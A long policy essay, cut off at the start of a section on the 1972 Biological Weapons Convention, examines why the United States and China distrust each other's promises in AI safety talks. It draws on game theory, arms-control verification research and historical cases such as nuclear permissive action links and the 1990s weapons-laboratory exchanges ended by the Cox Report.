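# Distrust Between Rival States in AI Safety Talks, and the Fear That Such Talks Are Exploited

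## Why a rival's promise about AI is hard to accept

The United States and China develop the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government has reason to fear what such systems might do in the other's hands or outside anyone's control. Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* lists dangers the two might agree on: non-state groups making biological weapons, hackers crippling national infrastructure, and AI models going rogue. Safety dialogues are talks about preventing such dangers, whether between governments or experts, and whether or not they produce a binding agreement. They face two kinds of distrust. Each side doubts that the other would keep a promise to hold back, and each suspects the other of strategic exploitation, that is, using the talks to gain technology, intelligence, time, concessions or reputation at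 its expense.

In September 2026, shortly before Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited President Donald Trump in Washington, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks expressed the American side of this distrust. With China, he told Fox News, "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). He was reworking "trust, but verify", the proverb Ronald Reagan liked to quote during arms talks with the Soviet Union, and he concluded that the United States should not slow down.

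Others accepted his premise but drew a different conclusion. Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argued that a pact needs neither trust nor shared values, as long as both governments agree on which catastrophes they want to avoid. Wagman used to run Israel's authority against money laundering, a field in which states that dislike each other cooperate all the time. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, also pointed to shared interest, citing the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. But George Chen, a consultant at the Asia Group, told The Straits Times in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built".

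Sacks and Wagman disagree less than they seem to. Neither expects rivals to trust each other. Wagman also concedes that verification, which means collecting evidence that lets one party judge whether the other is keeping an agreement, can't be perfect. She wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the rational choice. They differ mainly over how much detection AI allows and how much would be enough. Political scientists have spent half a century studying how much detection is enough, mostly for agreements about missiles.

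### Fear, promises and signals

Two governments can end up in a race even if neither wants to dominate the other. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each looks after itself. The result is the security dilemma, in which, as Jervis wrote in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978), policies that increase one state's security tend to decrease that of others. In AI, Washington uses export controls to limit the sale of advanced chips to China, partly so that a military rival cannot train the best models. To Beijing, these limits look like an attempt to hold China down, and the sensible response is to build chips and models at home as fast as possible. Washington then sees its rival rushing to develop AI. The same suspicion affects how each side views AI safety. According to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), Chinese officials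 have watched Washington invoke national security to justify blacklists, and they fear that it could use AI safety in a similar way.

Even a sincere promise about AI is hard for a rival to accept, because intentions and opportunities change. A commitment problem exists when nobody believes a promise because the promiser may later gain by breaking it and no one can enforce it. The political scientist James Fearon made this one of the standard explanations of war. Two states may both prefer a bargain to fighting and still fail to reach one, because one of them expects to grow stronger and cannot bind itself not to use that strength. Similarly, a government may sincerely agree to hold back on AI while its laboratories are level with its rival's, then change its mind after a breakthrough, and the rival would have no court in which to sue.

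Trust has a less emotional meaning in this literature than in ordinary speech. Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, treats it as a belief about motives. One state trusts another to the extent that it thinks the other would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A government can get this wrong by trusting a state that would cheat or by refusing a partner that would have kept its word.

Statements do little to reduce distrust, since a government that planned to cheat would make the same ones. A costly signal does more, because it is an act that a state with bad intentions would be unwilling to take. A Chinese account with links to state media asked for something close to this before the September summit. It wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules were equally effective for its own AI companies. Binding its own companies in the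 middle of a race would put the United States at a disadvantage, so doing it would be evidence of good intentions. An American sceptic could similarly ask Beijing to stop its laboratories from distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Such signals are riskier the more persuasive they are, because a concession has to hurt the sender to prove anything, and a large one leaves the sender exposed if the other side turns out to be untrustworthy.

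A state that cares about relative gains judges an agreement by the gap it leaves between the two parties, and may reject one that benefits both. Suppose that a jointly developed safety method improves American systems by one unit and Chinese systems by three. An American official who worries about the balance of power would still reject it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe this as a reason for the leading state to refuse cooperation. The state that is behind may object to an agreement that preserves the existing gap. One estimate puts China's compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, at about a seventh of America's. A freeze at present levels would apply the same rule to both countries but preserve that gap. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, sees a parallel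 in nuclear weapons, where China appears to be building towards parity before it will negotiate limits.

### How much trust restraint requires

A small game makes these ideas more precise. Two governments each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back on a dangerous line of AI development or race ahead. The numbers below are invented and represent how much a government values each outcome.

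| | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **We restrain** | 4 for us, 4 for them | 0 for us, 3 for them |
| **We race** | 3 for us, 0 for them | 2 for us, 2 for them |

Both governments like joint restraint best. Even a government that knew it could get away with cheating would not want to, since racing against a partner who holds back brings 3 and joint restraint brings 4. It fears the 0 it would get if it held back while the other side raced. Let p be the chance it assigns to the other side's restraint, which is trust in Kydd's sense. Restraint then brings 4p on average, and racing brings 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice only if p exceeds 2/3. A government that puts p at 60 per cent will race, although it would have preferred joint restraint, and a rival able to do the same calculation will lower its own estimate of the chance that this government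 holds back.

Now give our government some ability to watch. With probability d it catches a cheating rival in time and goes back to racing, so that it ends up with 2 and not 0. Restraint is now worth 4p + 2d(1 − p), and it beats racing when

p > (2 − 2d) / (3 − 2d).

If d is 0.8, the threshold drops to about 0.29. A government can then think its rival will probably cheat and still be right to restrain itself, which is roughly Wagman's point. The formula sets the threshold a little too high, because it ignores the chance that the rival would catch the government cheating. If each side has a 0.8 chance of catching the other, the threshold is about 0.18.

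These results depend heavily on the value of 3 given to racing alone. Suppose that a government believes a lead in AI would bring lasting dominance, and so values racing alone at 5. Racing now brings 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from restraint for any p. In a single round, no degree of trust is enough to make restraint the better choice. Perfect knowledge of what the rival is doing does not help either, because the government would gain by racing even if it knew the rival was holding back.

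The rival's ability to observe us does help. Suppose it detects our cheating with probability c and resumes racing, which brings our payoff back down to 2. Cheating on a faithful partner then has an expected payoff of 5(1 − c) + 2c, or 5 − 3c, while keeping faith yields 4. Restraint is the better choice only if c exceeds 1/3, and c must be higher still if we don't trust the partner completely. If each side has an even chance of catching the other, the trust required is back at 2/3; if both chances are 0.8, it is about 0.22. A government that wants others to believe its promise therefore has an interest in letting them watch, although governments don't usually think of foreign inspectors this way.

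Repeated dealings can also give a government some reason to keep its promise. Suppose its rival cooperates until the first betrayal and never afterwards. If cheating is always discovered eventually, the government in our example does better to keep its promise as long as it thinks the probability of another round is above 1/3. But if one side can win a prize that settles the contest for good, there are no later rounds and this argument no longer holds.

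The 5 makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model in which each party does better by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. Jervis used the model to list what favours cooperation: small losses for the victim of exploitation, small gains for the exploiter, large gains from mutual cooperation, large losses when both refuse, and an expectation on each side that the other will cooperate. Each of these is a number in the example that somebody could try to change.

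The game gives both sides the same payoffs, which may not hold for AI. Chan (2026) argues in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese policymakers worry less than American AI executives about superhuman systems and more about political and social stability, and that they think any point of runaway progress is still far off. If Beijing valued joint restraint at 2.5 and Washington valued it at 4, Beijing would race however much it trusted Washington. An American negotiator might mistake this different estimate of the danger for bad faith.

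The game also treats each country as one player, but companies race each other inside each country, and The Korea Times says American laboratories face the fiercest pressure from their American competitors. Monitoring in the game never raises a false alarm, but real intelligence services regularly do, and a false alarm in a tense month could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. Nobody knows the payoffs either, because the value of racing alone is a guess about a technology that does not exist yet. Two advisers in the same government may put that value at 3 and at 5 and reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence about the rival.

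Perhaps the largest omission is that d and c cost nothing.

### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

States seldom agree to limit their arms, even though monitoring could replace much of the trust they lack. A state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect it. With enough monitoring, the other side can detect cheating at once and respond, so the agreement no longer depends on good motives. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute the rarity of these agreements to the transparency–security trade-off, in which inspection open enough to expose cheating may also expose secrets and so weaken the inspected state.

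Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches. Sometimes satellites and spies are enough, and no inspector has to set foot in the country. That is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the watcher notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by having a deal, G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than under punishment, k is the cost of the effort, and δ is the weight states give to the next period. The left-hand side is the reward the cheater stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The faster a secret programme can succeed, and the more its success would change the balance of power, the better the watching has to be.

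If spying reveals too little, the suspected state can raise τ by allowing inspections. It must be open enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so open that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the bargain, whether by attacking or by arming against the weaknesses it has found. If no level of openness meets both conditions, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, a deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat and however slow the response. In the hard cases, a second commitment problem blocks agreement, because the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns.

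Iraq is the case that ended worst. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it kept obstructing inspectors. In recordings captured after the 2003 invasion, Saddam Hussein and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. They had reason to worry, because the United States was helping his domestic opponents and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to see the presidential palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam lived in them. They also needed to question the office that concealed the programmes, which ran his personal security as well. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

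A state may also refuse inspection to hide a weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of land and air forces because its stocks had run low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want foreigners to see "the bareness of the cupboard". France, which relied on a British guarantee against Germany, might have concluded that the guarantee was worthless. In the same years, states agreed to limit battleships without any inspectors, because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide from spies. A government today might likewise keep inspectors out of its AI laboratories to hide that they are further behind or less secure than its rival believes.

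The trade-off can ease. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American policymakers eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors would have learned about stealth technology and industrial processes. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, American officials proposed access to a single production site. They also devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty followed. It is a good example for the theory, but the change in inspections may not fully explain it, because Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and much else in Soviet policy changed with him. Coe and Vaynman chose which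 cases to study, but the arms races in those settings account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries, so the trade-off is at least not limited to minor cases.

### Why AI is harder than missiles

Promises about missiles were also hard to accept at first. When the superpowers discussed a freeze in 1964, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities. The United States wanted inspectors on the ground to tell them apart, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, while the missiles sat in hardened silos. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the first limits on long-range missiles followed. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute the change mainly to the rockets becoming easier to tell apart from missiles. Coe and Vaynman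 had credited better satellites, and both developments probably helped.

Vaynman and Volpe generalise from such episodes with two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much an inspector learns by accident. Civilian nuclear plants are hard to distinguish from military ones, but nuclear technology is separate from most other things a state does, so many countries have accepted inspectors. A technology that is both hard to distinguish and widely integrated falls into what they call a dead zone, where an agreement needs intrusive inspection that no state can safely allow. They coded twenty-four military technologies and placed drones, cyber weapons, motor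 vehicles, modern biotechnology and spacecraft since 1970 in the dead zone, where they found almost no arms control agreements.

They expect the same problem with AI. The model that plans deliveries for a retailer may differ little from one that plans supplies for an army, and any difference is hidden in the software. An inspector who could examine the software closely enough to tell them apart would also learn much else, including details of valuable commercial products. This is a forecast rather than a finding, because their data cover weapons and weapon platforms but exclude technologies that only enable or improve weapons, as most AI does. Lonergan reaches a similar judgement, adding that rapid innovation and uncertainty about future military advantages make great powers reluctant to accept any limits.

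Copying makes a rival's promise about AI even harder to verify. A trained AI model is a large file of numbers. Two governments can watch a missile being cut up and know that there is one fewer, but they can't tell from a file's deletion whether other copies exist. Distillation can also transfer some of a model's abilities to another model without copying the file. Treaties that rely on counting objects are therefore hard to apply to models. Chips and data centres are more promising, since they are physical and the largest AI projects need many of them, but Bucknall and colleagues describe methods for verifying their use as still nascent.

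The other difficulty is judging how long a lead would last. In July 2026 a Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat American frontier models (those among the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) on several benchmarks, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). On that evidence, leads are short, and the payoff for racing alone looks more like the 3 in the game than the 5. But the leading American companies are trying to have AI systems develop better AI systems, and if that progress becomes self-reinforcing, a lead of a few months could become permanent. Trump assumed something similar when he said that "whoever wins AI wins." Chan reports that Chinese companies, which have less compute, think self-reinforcing progress is a long way off. So the two governments may be playing different games, with each misjudging what the other would do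 for a lead.

Agreement is hard whether leads are decisive or brief. The temptation to cheat is enormous if leads are decisive and smaller if they are brief, but in the second case a secret project can also be over sooner. The battleship builders of the 1920s had to hide their work for years, whereas developers can train a model in months. A government that discovers the project afterwards is too late to get back to the 2 in the table.

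Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to set rules for behaviour than to limit capabilities. A state can often see what another has done with a technology even if it cannot see what the other possesses. However, it can then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack on a payments system, but a late response is useless after an accident from which nobody recovers.

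### How a rival can exploit the talks

Even talks that involve no promise to hold back can leave a participant worse off. The most obvious danger is that the other side learns secrets. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials favour talks because they offer insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, and Chinese officials can hope for the same in return. A rival can also learn techniques that improve its own models, since some safety research makes models more capable as well as safer. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its training. A government can also use talks to stall, which Kimmel, a former American diplomat, counts among the reasons why both governments might want to talk and do nothing. It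 can try to extract concessions, perhaps looser chip controls, in return for cooperating against a common danger, which is why The Korea Times wanted the talks insulated from the wider economic contest. Finally, a government can use talks to improve its reputation, either abroad as a "responsible power" or at home by having something to announce after an otherwise unproductive summit.

Giving away a technique or a security flaw is the more serious danger, because a state cannot take it back, while an undeserved reputation for responsibility may fade with the next scandal. Bucknall and colleagues add that if two rivals build verification tools together, one could insert a flaw that later allows it to fake compliance. They think that developing the tools in the open, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would reduce this risk.

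American and Chinese suspicions are most alike on the subject of delay. American critics of talks suspect China of dragging out negotiations while its laboratories catch up. NIPP (2026), an occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, makes a general version of this complaint. It argues that Washington is so anxious to protect the process of arms control that it avoids confronting violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Chinese state media suspect the United States of using delay to hold China back. When the head of the American AI company Anthropic called for a slowdown in September 2026, they denounced it as a ploy to delay China's development. Both complaints could be sincere, since a delay helps whoever is ahead if everyone observes it, and helps the cheater if only the honest side does.

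Seeking an advantage from talks is not always bad faith, though. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies three reasons why states negotiate over weapons: disarmament, stability and advantage. Policymakers have usually pursued more than one at once, as the Nixon administration did in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles. The former officials who want talks with China because of what Washington might learn are also openly seeking an advantage. A charge of exploitation therefore requires evidence that the other side ended up worse off than it would have been without the talks, not just that its rival hoped to gain from them.

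## Nuclear safety help between rivals, from the Cold War to the Cox Report

The United States has had to decide more than once how far to help a nuclear rival with safety. In the 1960s it let the Soviet Union learn about a lock that prevents people from firing a nuclear weapon without permission. In the 1990s its weapons laboratories worked with China's on guarding nuclear material, and the work stopped after a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs. Advocates of AI talks tend to cite the Soviet episode. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites US–Soviet work on nuclear safety as evidence that rivals can cooperate even on matters close to their rivalry. The Chinese episode is a closer parallel to US–China AI talks because it involved the same two countries and ended in an accusation of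 exploitation.

### A lock worth giving away

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that blocks the firing sequence until someone enters a code, which the crew receives only when higher authorities release it. The Americans developed it because of their own allies. Around 1960, allied air forces in Europe had planes standing ready with American nuclear bombs, and at one airfield in Germany the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. He told visiting inspectors that he would shoot the pilot if the plane tried to leave without orders. Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist in the party, told him to shoot the bomb. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision that June to buy PALs for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those of American forces.

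The earliest PALs were little more than three-digit combination locks, some of which blocked the space where a firing component had to go. Electromechanical switches followed, and later models took six- or twelve-digit codes and disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses. Designers worried more that a thief with time and tools might wire around the lock, so they buried PALs deep inside the weapon and arranged for tampering to ruin it. PALs are meant to prevent unauthorized use by terrorists, rogue officers or an ally, while other devices protect against accidents such as fires and plane crashes.

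The United States had good reason to want Soviet weapons locked too, since a weapon that a rogue Soviet colonel could fire endangered American cities whatever the leaders in Moscow intended. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the new American locks in a public speech in Michigan, and American officials were content for Moscow to hear about them. They let the Soviets know that the locks existed, what they were for and that the United States thought them worth buying, but kept secret the circuitry, the codes and the way the locks fitted into warheads.

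This kind of help avoids most of the difficulties that make promises between rivals hard to accept. The Soviet Union made no promises that the United States would have needed to verify. Locks on Soviet weapons would make both countries safer, and the United States lost very little if the Soviet Union ignored the idea. It is hard to say how much the disclosure changed Soviet practice, because the Soviet government kept tight political control over its armed forces and had its own reasons to want locks on its bombs.

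Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has studied why Washington helped Moscow in this way and later turned other governments down. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), he stresses how complicated the technology is. Officials can share a simple device by describing the idea behind it. Sharing a complicated one requires know-how that people acquire by working together, and a full explanation may reveal something about the warhead around it, so experts on the two sides must already have some trust in each other. By this reasoning, PALs became harder to share as they improved, because the better ones were more deeply embedded in the weapon.

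### China and Pakistan

In 1982, China asked for American help with PALs through Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who was visiting the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, reports that Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. The legal argument was also weak, since the treaty's ban on assistance covers states without nuclear weapons, and it defines China as a nuclear-weapon state. By 1994, Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, and his colleagues suspected that China might have got help with PALs from Russia instead.

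The legal objection was stronger for Pakistan, which the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary that applies the history of PALs to AI, American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to launch if it had better control over them, which would raise the overall danger. After the attacks of September 2001, Washington paid for equipment and training to help Pakistan guard its arsenal, but withheld PALs.

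The fear was reasonable, because something similar had happened in the United States. American commanders resisted PALs for years, then accepted them when they saw that the locks gave them more freedom. In a crisis they could disperse locked weapons, making them harder for an enemy to destroy or capture, and still control their use. Locks can therefore change what a government dares to do with its weapons, even though they don't make the weapons more powerful.

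The PAL story gives only limited support to the fear of exploitation, because nobody has shown that the Soviet Union gained an advantage from what it learned. The Pakistani case does show how safety help could backfire even when the recipient is sincere. Those who favour contact can fairly say that the United States made itself safer by informing an enemy, although the idea it shared was simple enough to explain in a speech.

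### What the weapons laboratories did together

Contacts between American and Chinese weapons scientists grew out of the scientific visits that followed the diplomatic opening of the 1970s, and both countries used them to learn about each other's programmes. Agnew picked up rock cores in the tunnels at Lop Nur and gave them to scientists at Los Alamos to analyse how the ground carried seismic waves. Three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990 had links to foreign intelligence analysis. Hecker says the hosts knew this and showed them a great deal anyway.

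A formal programme, the US–China Arms Control Technical Exchange, followed in 1994. Washington wanted China to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests, and was worried about Chinese nuclear assistance to Pakistan and about theft. The Soviet collapse had just shown how badly a nuclear state could lose control of its nuclear material, and when Hecker toured China's main civilian nuclear institute in March 1994, he found safety and security practices lax or absent. The Chinese weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, wanted a broader programme. Its list of possible topics included laser fusion, shock-wave physics and computational physics, and its scientists were also interested in making weapons safer. The State Department at first approved only non-proliferation and the safeguarding of material, and weapons safety, the subject closest to PALs, stayed off the programme.

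The joint work was modest. In the first two years the scientists held five large workshops and many smaller meetings, on subjects such as export controls, atmospheric modelling and treaty monitoring. In mid-1998 they set up a demonstration near Beijing to show Chinese officials and plant managers a complete, working system for protecting and accounting for nuclear material. They also wrote a primer on the subject in English and Chinese. Late that year they were planning to study, with the institute that had run China's nuclear tests, how to detect secret tests from seismic signals.

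Marco Di Capua, a physicist who handled Chinese affairs at the Livermore weapons laboratory, described the precautions in *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a collection of critical essays from Stanford University. A group drawn from several government departments and the White House had to approve every topic. Chinese visitors stayed out of the classified areas, apart from courtesy calls at the director's office. Americans travelling to China brought their own interpreters, booked their own hotels and spoke English even if they knew Chinese. Counterintelligence officers briefed them before the trip and questioned them afterwards. At its peak, the programme paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each of three laboratories. Each country covered its own costs.

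The scientists had no right to inspect each other's weapons work, and a friendly visit could reveal little about it. In October 1994, for example, Hecker led a delegation to the Academy's headquarters in Sichuan. His hosts told him that China needed a few more nuclear tests before the ban, to make its weapons safer. That same week, without his knowledge, they carried out one at Lop Nur. Hecker cites later research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, who found that this test was meant to prove the principles of a more advanced generation of warheads, which would eventually let China put several on one missile. A test in 1996 did demonstrate a safer explosive, so the hosts' account was incomplete rather than invented, but an American sceptic could reasonably hold the omission against them.

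### What the Cox Committee alleged

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to find out whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. That October it broadened the inquiry to include espionage at the nuclear weapons laboratories, because a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995 with evidence that China held secret information about American warheads, especially the W-88, a submarine missile warhead. The House Select Committee's five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously approved the *Cox Report* (1999), and a redacted version was made public that May. The report alleged that China had stolen design information on the neutron bomb and on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles.

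The case against the laboratory exchanges was much weaker. In the passages that Johnston and colleagues reproduce, the committee wrote that senior Chinese weapons scientists had come to the laboratories to collect intelligence, and that meeting American scientists outside official sessions during visits and conferences made the Americans easier to target. It accused Chinese scientists of misleading the Americans about their aims. It also complained, with some justification, that the government had never properly weighed the risks of the exchanges against the benefits. Its recommendations, which the Arms Control Association reprinted, included an examination of those risks by the inspectors general of five agencies. But the committee did not trace any particular loss to an exchange. In the most important case, the dates make a link less likely, because the informant appeared in 1995 and the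 first joint workshops took place in 1996. The public record does not rule out the possibility that earlier visits played a part.

The Stanford critics attacked the quality of the evidence. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had advised several presidents, objected that the committee gave readers no way to judge how much China had learned from spying and how much from open publications or its own research. The committee also made factual mistakes, such as stating that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, when it had deployed three types. Panofsky doubted that stolen computer codes would have let China field a new design without nuclear tests. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, he complained that the committee itself had not tried to balance costs and benefits. Lewis Franklin, another critic, counted about 35 pages on nuclear weapons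 in the public report of some 900 pages, and those 35 contained 13 of its 1,886 references.

The critics' case also had weaknesses. They worked from the public version of the report and acknowledged that some of the committee's evidence might be classified. Di Capua was defending a programme he had taken part in, and he had helped write the bilingual primer. He said the committee alleged that the exchanges were a "pipeline" for secrets, which is a stronger claim than any in the passage he quoted.

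In 1999 a panel of specialists under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the intelligence agencies' own damage assessment. The panel found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, including at least basic design information on the W-88, and that this had probably sped up parts of its weapons programme. It thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it saw no sign yet that China had used the stolen data to modernise its deployed missiles. The assessment listed spying, contact with foreign scientists, conferences, publications, leaks and Chinese research as sources of China's knowledge, and concluded that nobody could determine how much each had contributed.

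Espionage was more than an allegation, but the committee's larger claims about what China had taken and what it would build with it remained unproved, as did the suspicion that the leak came from Los Alamos. The government dismissed a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee, and held him in solitary confinement while it prepared to try him for moving restricted files to an insecure computer. It never charged him with spying. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker calls Lee's breaches of security egregious, but he says that no one has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos in the nearly thirty years since.

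### How the exchanges ended

Congress and federal agencies discouraged further contact, but the Chinese side cancelled most of the meetings. In February 1999 the Chinese test institute told the Americans the seismic work would have to wait. A senior Chinese arms control official, Sha Zukang, then withdrew from a meeting at an American weapons laboratory, saying his presence would inflame passions. China soon cut off all contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years.

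When relations improved under President George W. Bush, Hecker tried to revive the programme. Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons academy, was in favour. But Qian Shaojun, the general responsible for Chinese nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter from a senior American official stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get his colleagues to agree that it had been legal, but not that it had benefited both countries, because after the Cox Report they believed the United States could not have gained from the exchanges.

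The general's demand mattered to China's weapons scientists, though Washington might take it for pedantry. Hu told Hecker that the accusations had circulated widely in the Chinese media and that most people believed them. Even relatives and friends of scientists who had spent their lives building China's bomb thought the scientists had copied it from the Americans. The letter would have been a credible signal to them because American politicians would have taken a political risk by contradicting a popular accusation in writing. Brooks answered that the Chinese would have to get over it. Neither the Bush administration nor its successor sent the letter.

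The weapons laboratories never resumed the programme, although civilian institutes went back to working together. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved security at eleven facilities that held radioactive material, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security (NTI, 2026). Experts without authority to negotiate still met at the centre in July 2026.

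Russia's weapons institutes, meanwhile, began working with the Chinese academy in the early 1990s. Hecker finds signs that this collaboration has continued, mostly on science relevant to weapons and much less on security and safeguards. The United States lost one of its few ways to observe the Chinese programme, and China modernised its arsenal without American cooperation. The public evidence does not show that the exchanges left the United States worse off. Those who fear exploitation have better evidence that China was stealing warhead secrets while sending its weapons scientists on friendly visits, and that the Americans could not detect the theft from how friendly the visits were.

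### How far the comparison with AI holds

One of the two lessons RAND draws from PALs for AI is that experts should start talking early, because earlier engagement helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate and the lack of it hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. This fits Pakistan better than China. By 1994 American weapons scientists had been receiving Chinese colleagues for sixteen years and had twice toured China's test site, yet Washington still excluded weapons safety from the programme. Contact may have been necessary, but it did not outweigh suspicion. It did have some lasting effect, since several of the scientists who had met in the 1980s and 1990s restarted civilian work after 2004. The cases are few and differed in their laws, arsenals and alliances, so nobody can say how much the earlier meetings contributed.

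RAND's other lesson is to be careful about what to share. An early PAL was separate from the explosive it guarded, so an American could explain the PAL without explaining the explosive. AI safety techniques are often harder to separate from the model's abilities, which makes the satellite affair that gave the Cox Committee its first task a closer comparison. After a Chinese rocket carrying an American satellite failed in 1996, the insurer asked for an independent review, and an employee of the satellite's maker, Loral, chaired it. The reviewers correctly suggested that the rocket's guidance unit had failed in a different way from the one Chinese engineers had identified. Loral sent the preliminary findings to China without government approval. Everyone involved had an honest interest in preventing another crash, but making the rocket more reliable also made it better, and the committee thought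 that the correction could help China's mobile missiles. The Stanford critics considered this possible but unlikely. Loral later paid $14 million to settle the government's case, and Hughes, another satellite company, paid $32 million over similar dealings.

RAND therefore recommends keeping to subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, where a rival would learn little about building models. The United States might also learn something, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote required some form of incident reporting. The advice is sensible, but the laboratory exchanges suggest two problems with it. The first is that the safest topics may not interest the people whose cooperation matters. Hu told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks, and that the rest cared about basic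 science and maintaining warheads.

The other problem is that know-how about organising research can be worth more than a technical secret. Hecker believes that the Chinese visitors mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories recruited scientists, kept talented people interested and checked their computer codes against experiments. China later rebuilt its weapons academy along similar lines, with its own graduate school. Hecker uses this to defend the exchanges, arguing that China did not depend on stolen designs. A sceptic could agree and still object that the visitors took home knowledge more lasting than a weapon design. Chinese students and returning scientists brought back the same lessons from American universities, so the exchanges may have added little. Still, a government that plans to discuss only procedures with a rival AI power should not assume that they are worthless to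 the rival.

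## Two promises made without inspection: biological weapons and commercial cyber theft

The United States explained its nuclear locks and its methods of guarding nuclear material without requiring a promise in return. By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the agreement on commercial cyber theft that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in September 2015 consisted almost entirely of promises, and neither gave one side a right to inspect the other. The Soviet Union violated the convention on an enormous scale for more than fourteen years before a defector exposed it. Break-ins by Chinese hackers fell around the time of the 2015 agreement, though the agreement may not have been the cause, and by 2018 the United States was again accusing China of theft.

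### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses or toxins to kill or injure people, animals or plants. Britain had also given up such weapons and proposed a treaty against them. The Soviet Union resisted at first, then agreed in 1971 to negotiate. Leitenberg, who co-wrote a long history of the Soviet programme, notes in his 2014 testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, that the superpowers cut a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification from the British draft. The final treaty, which took effect in March 1975, bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention and transfer of biological weapons.

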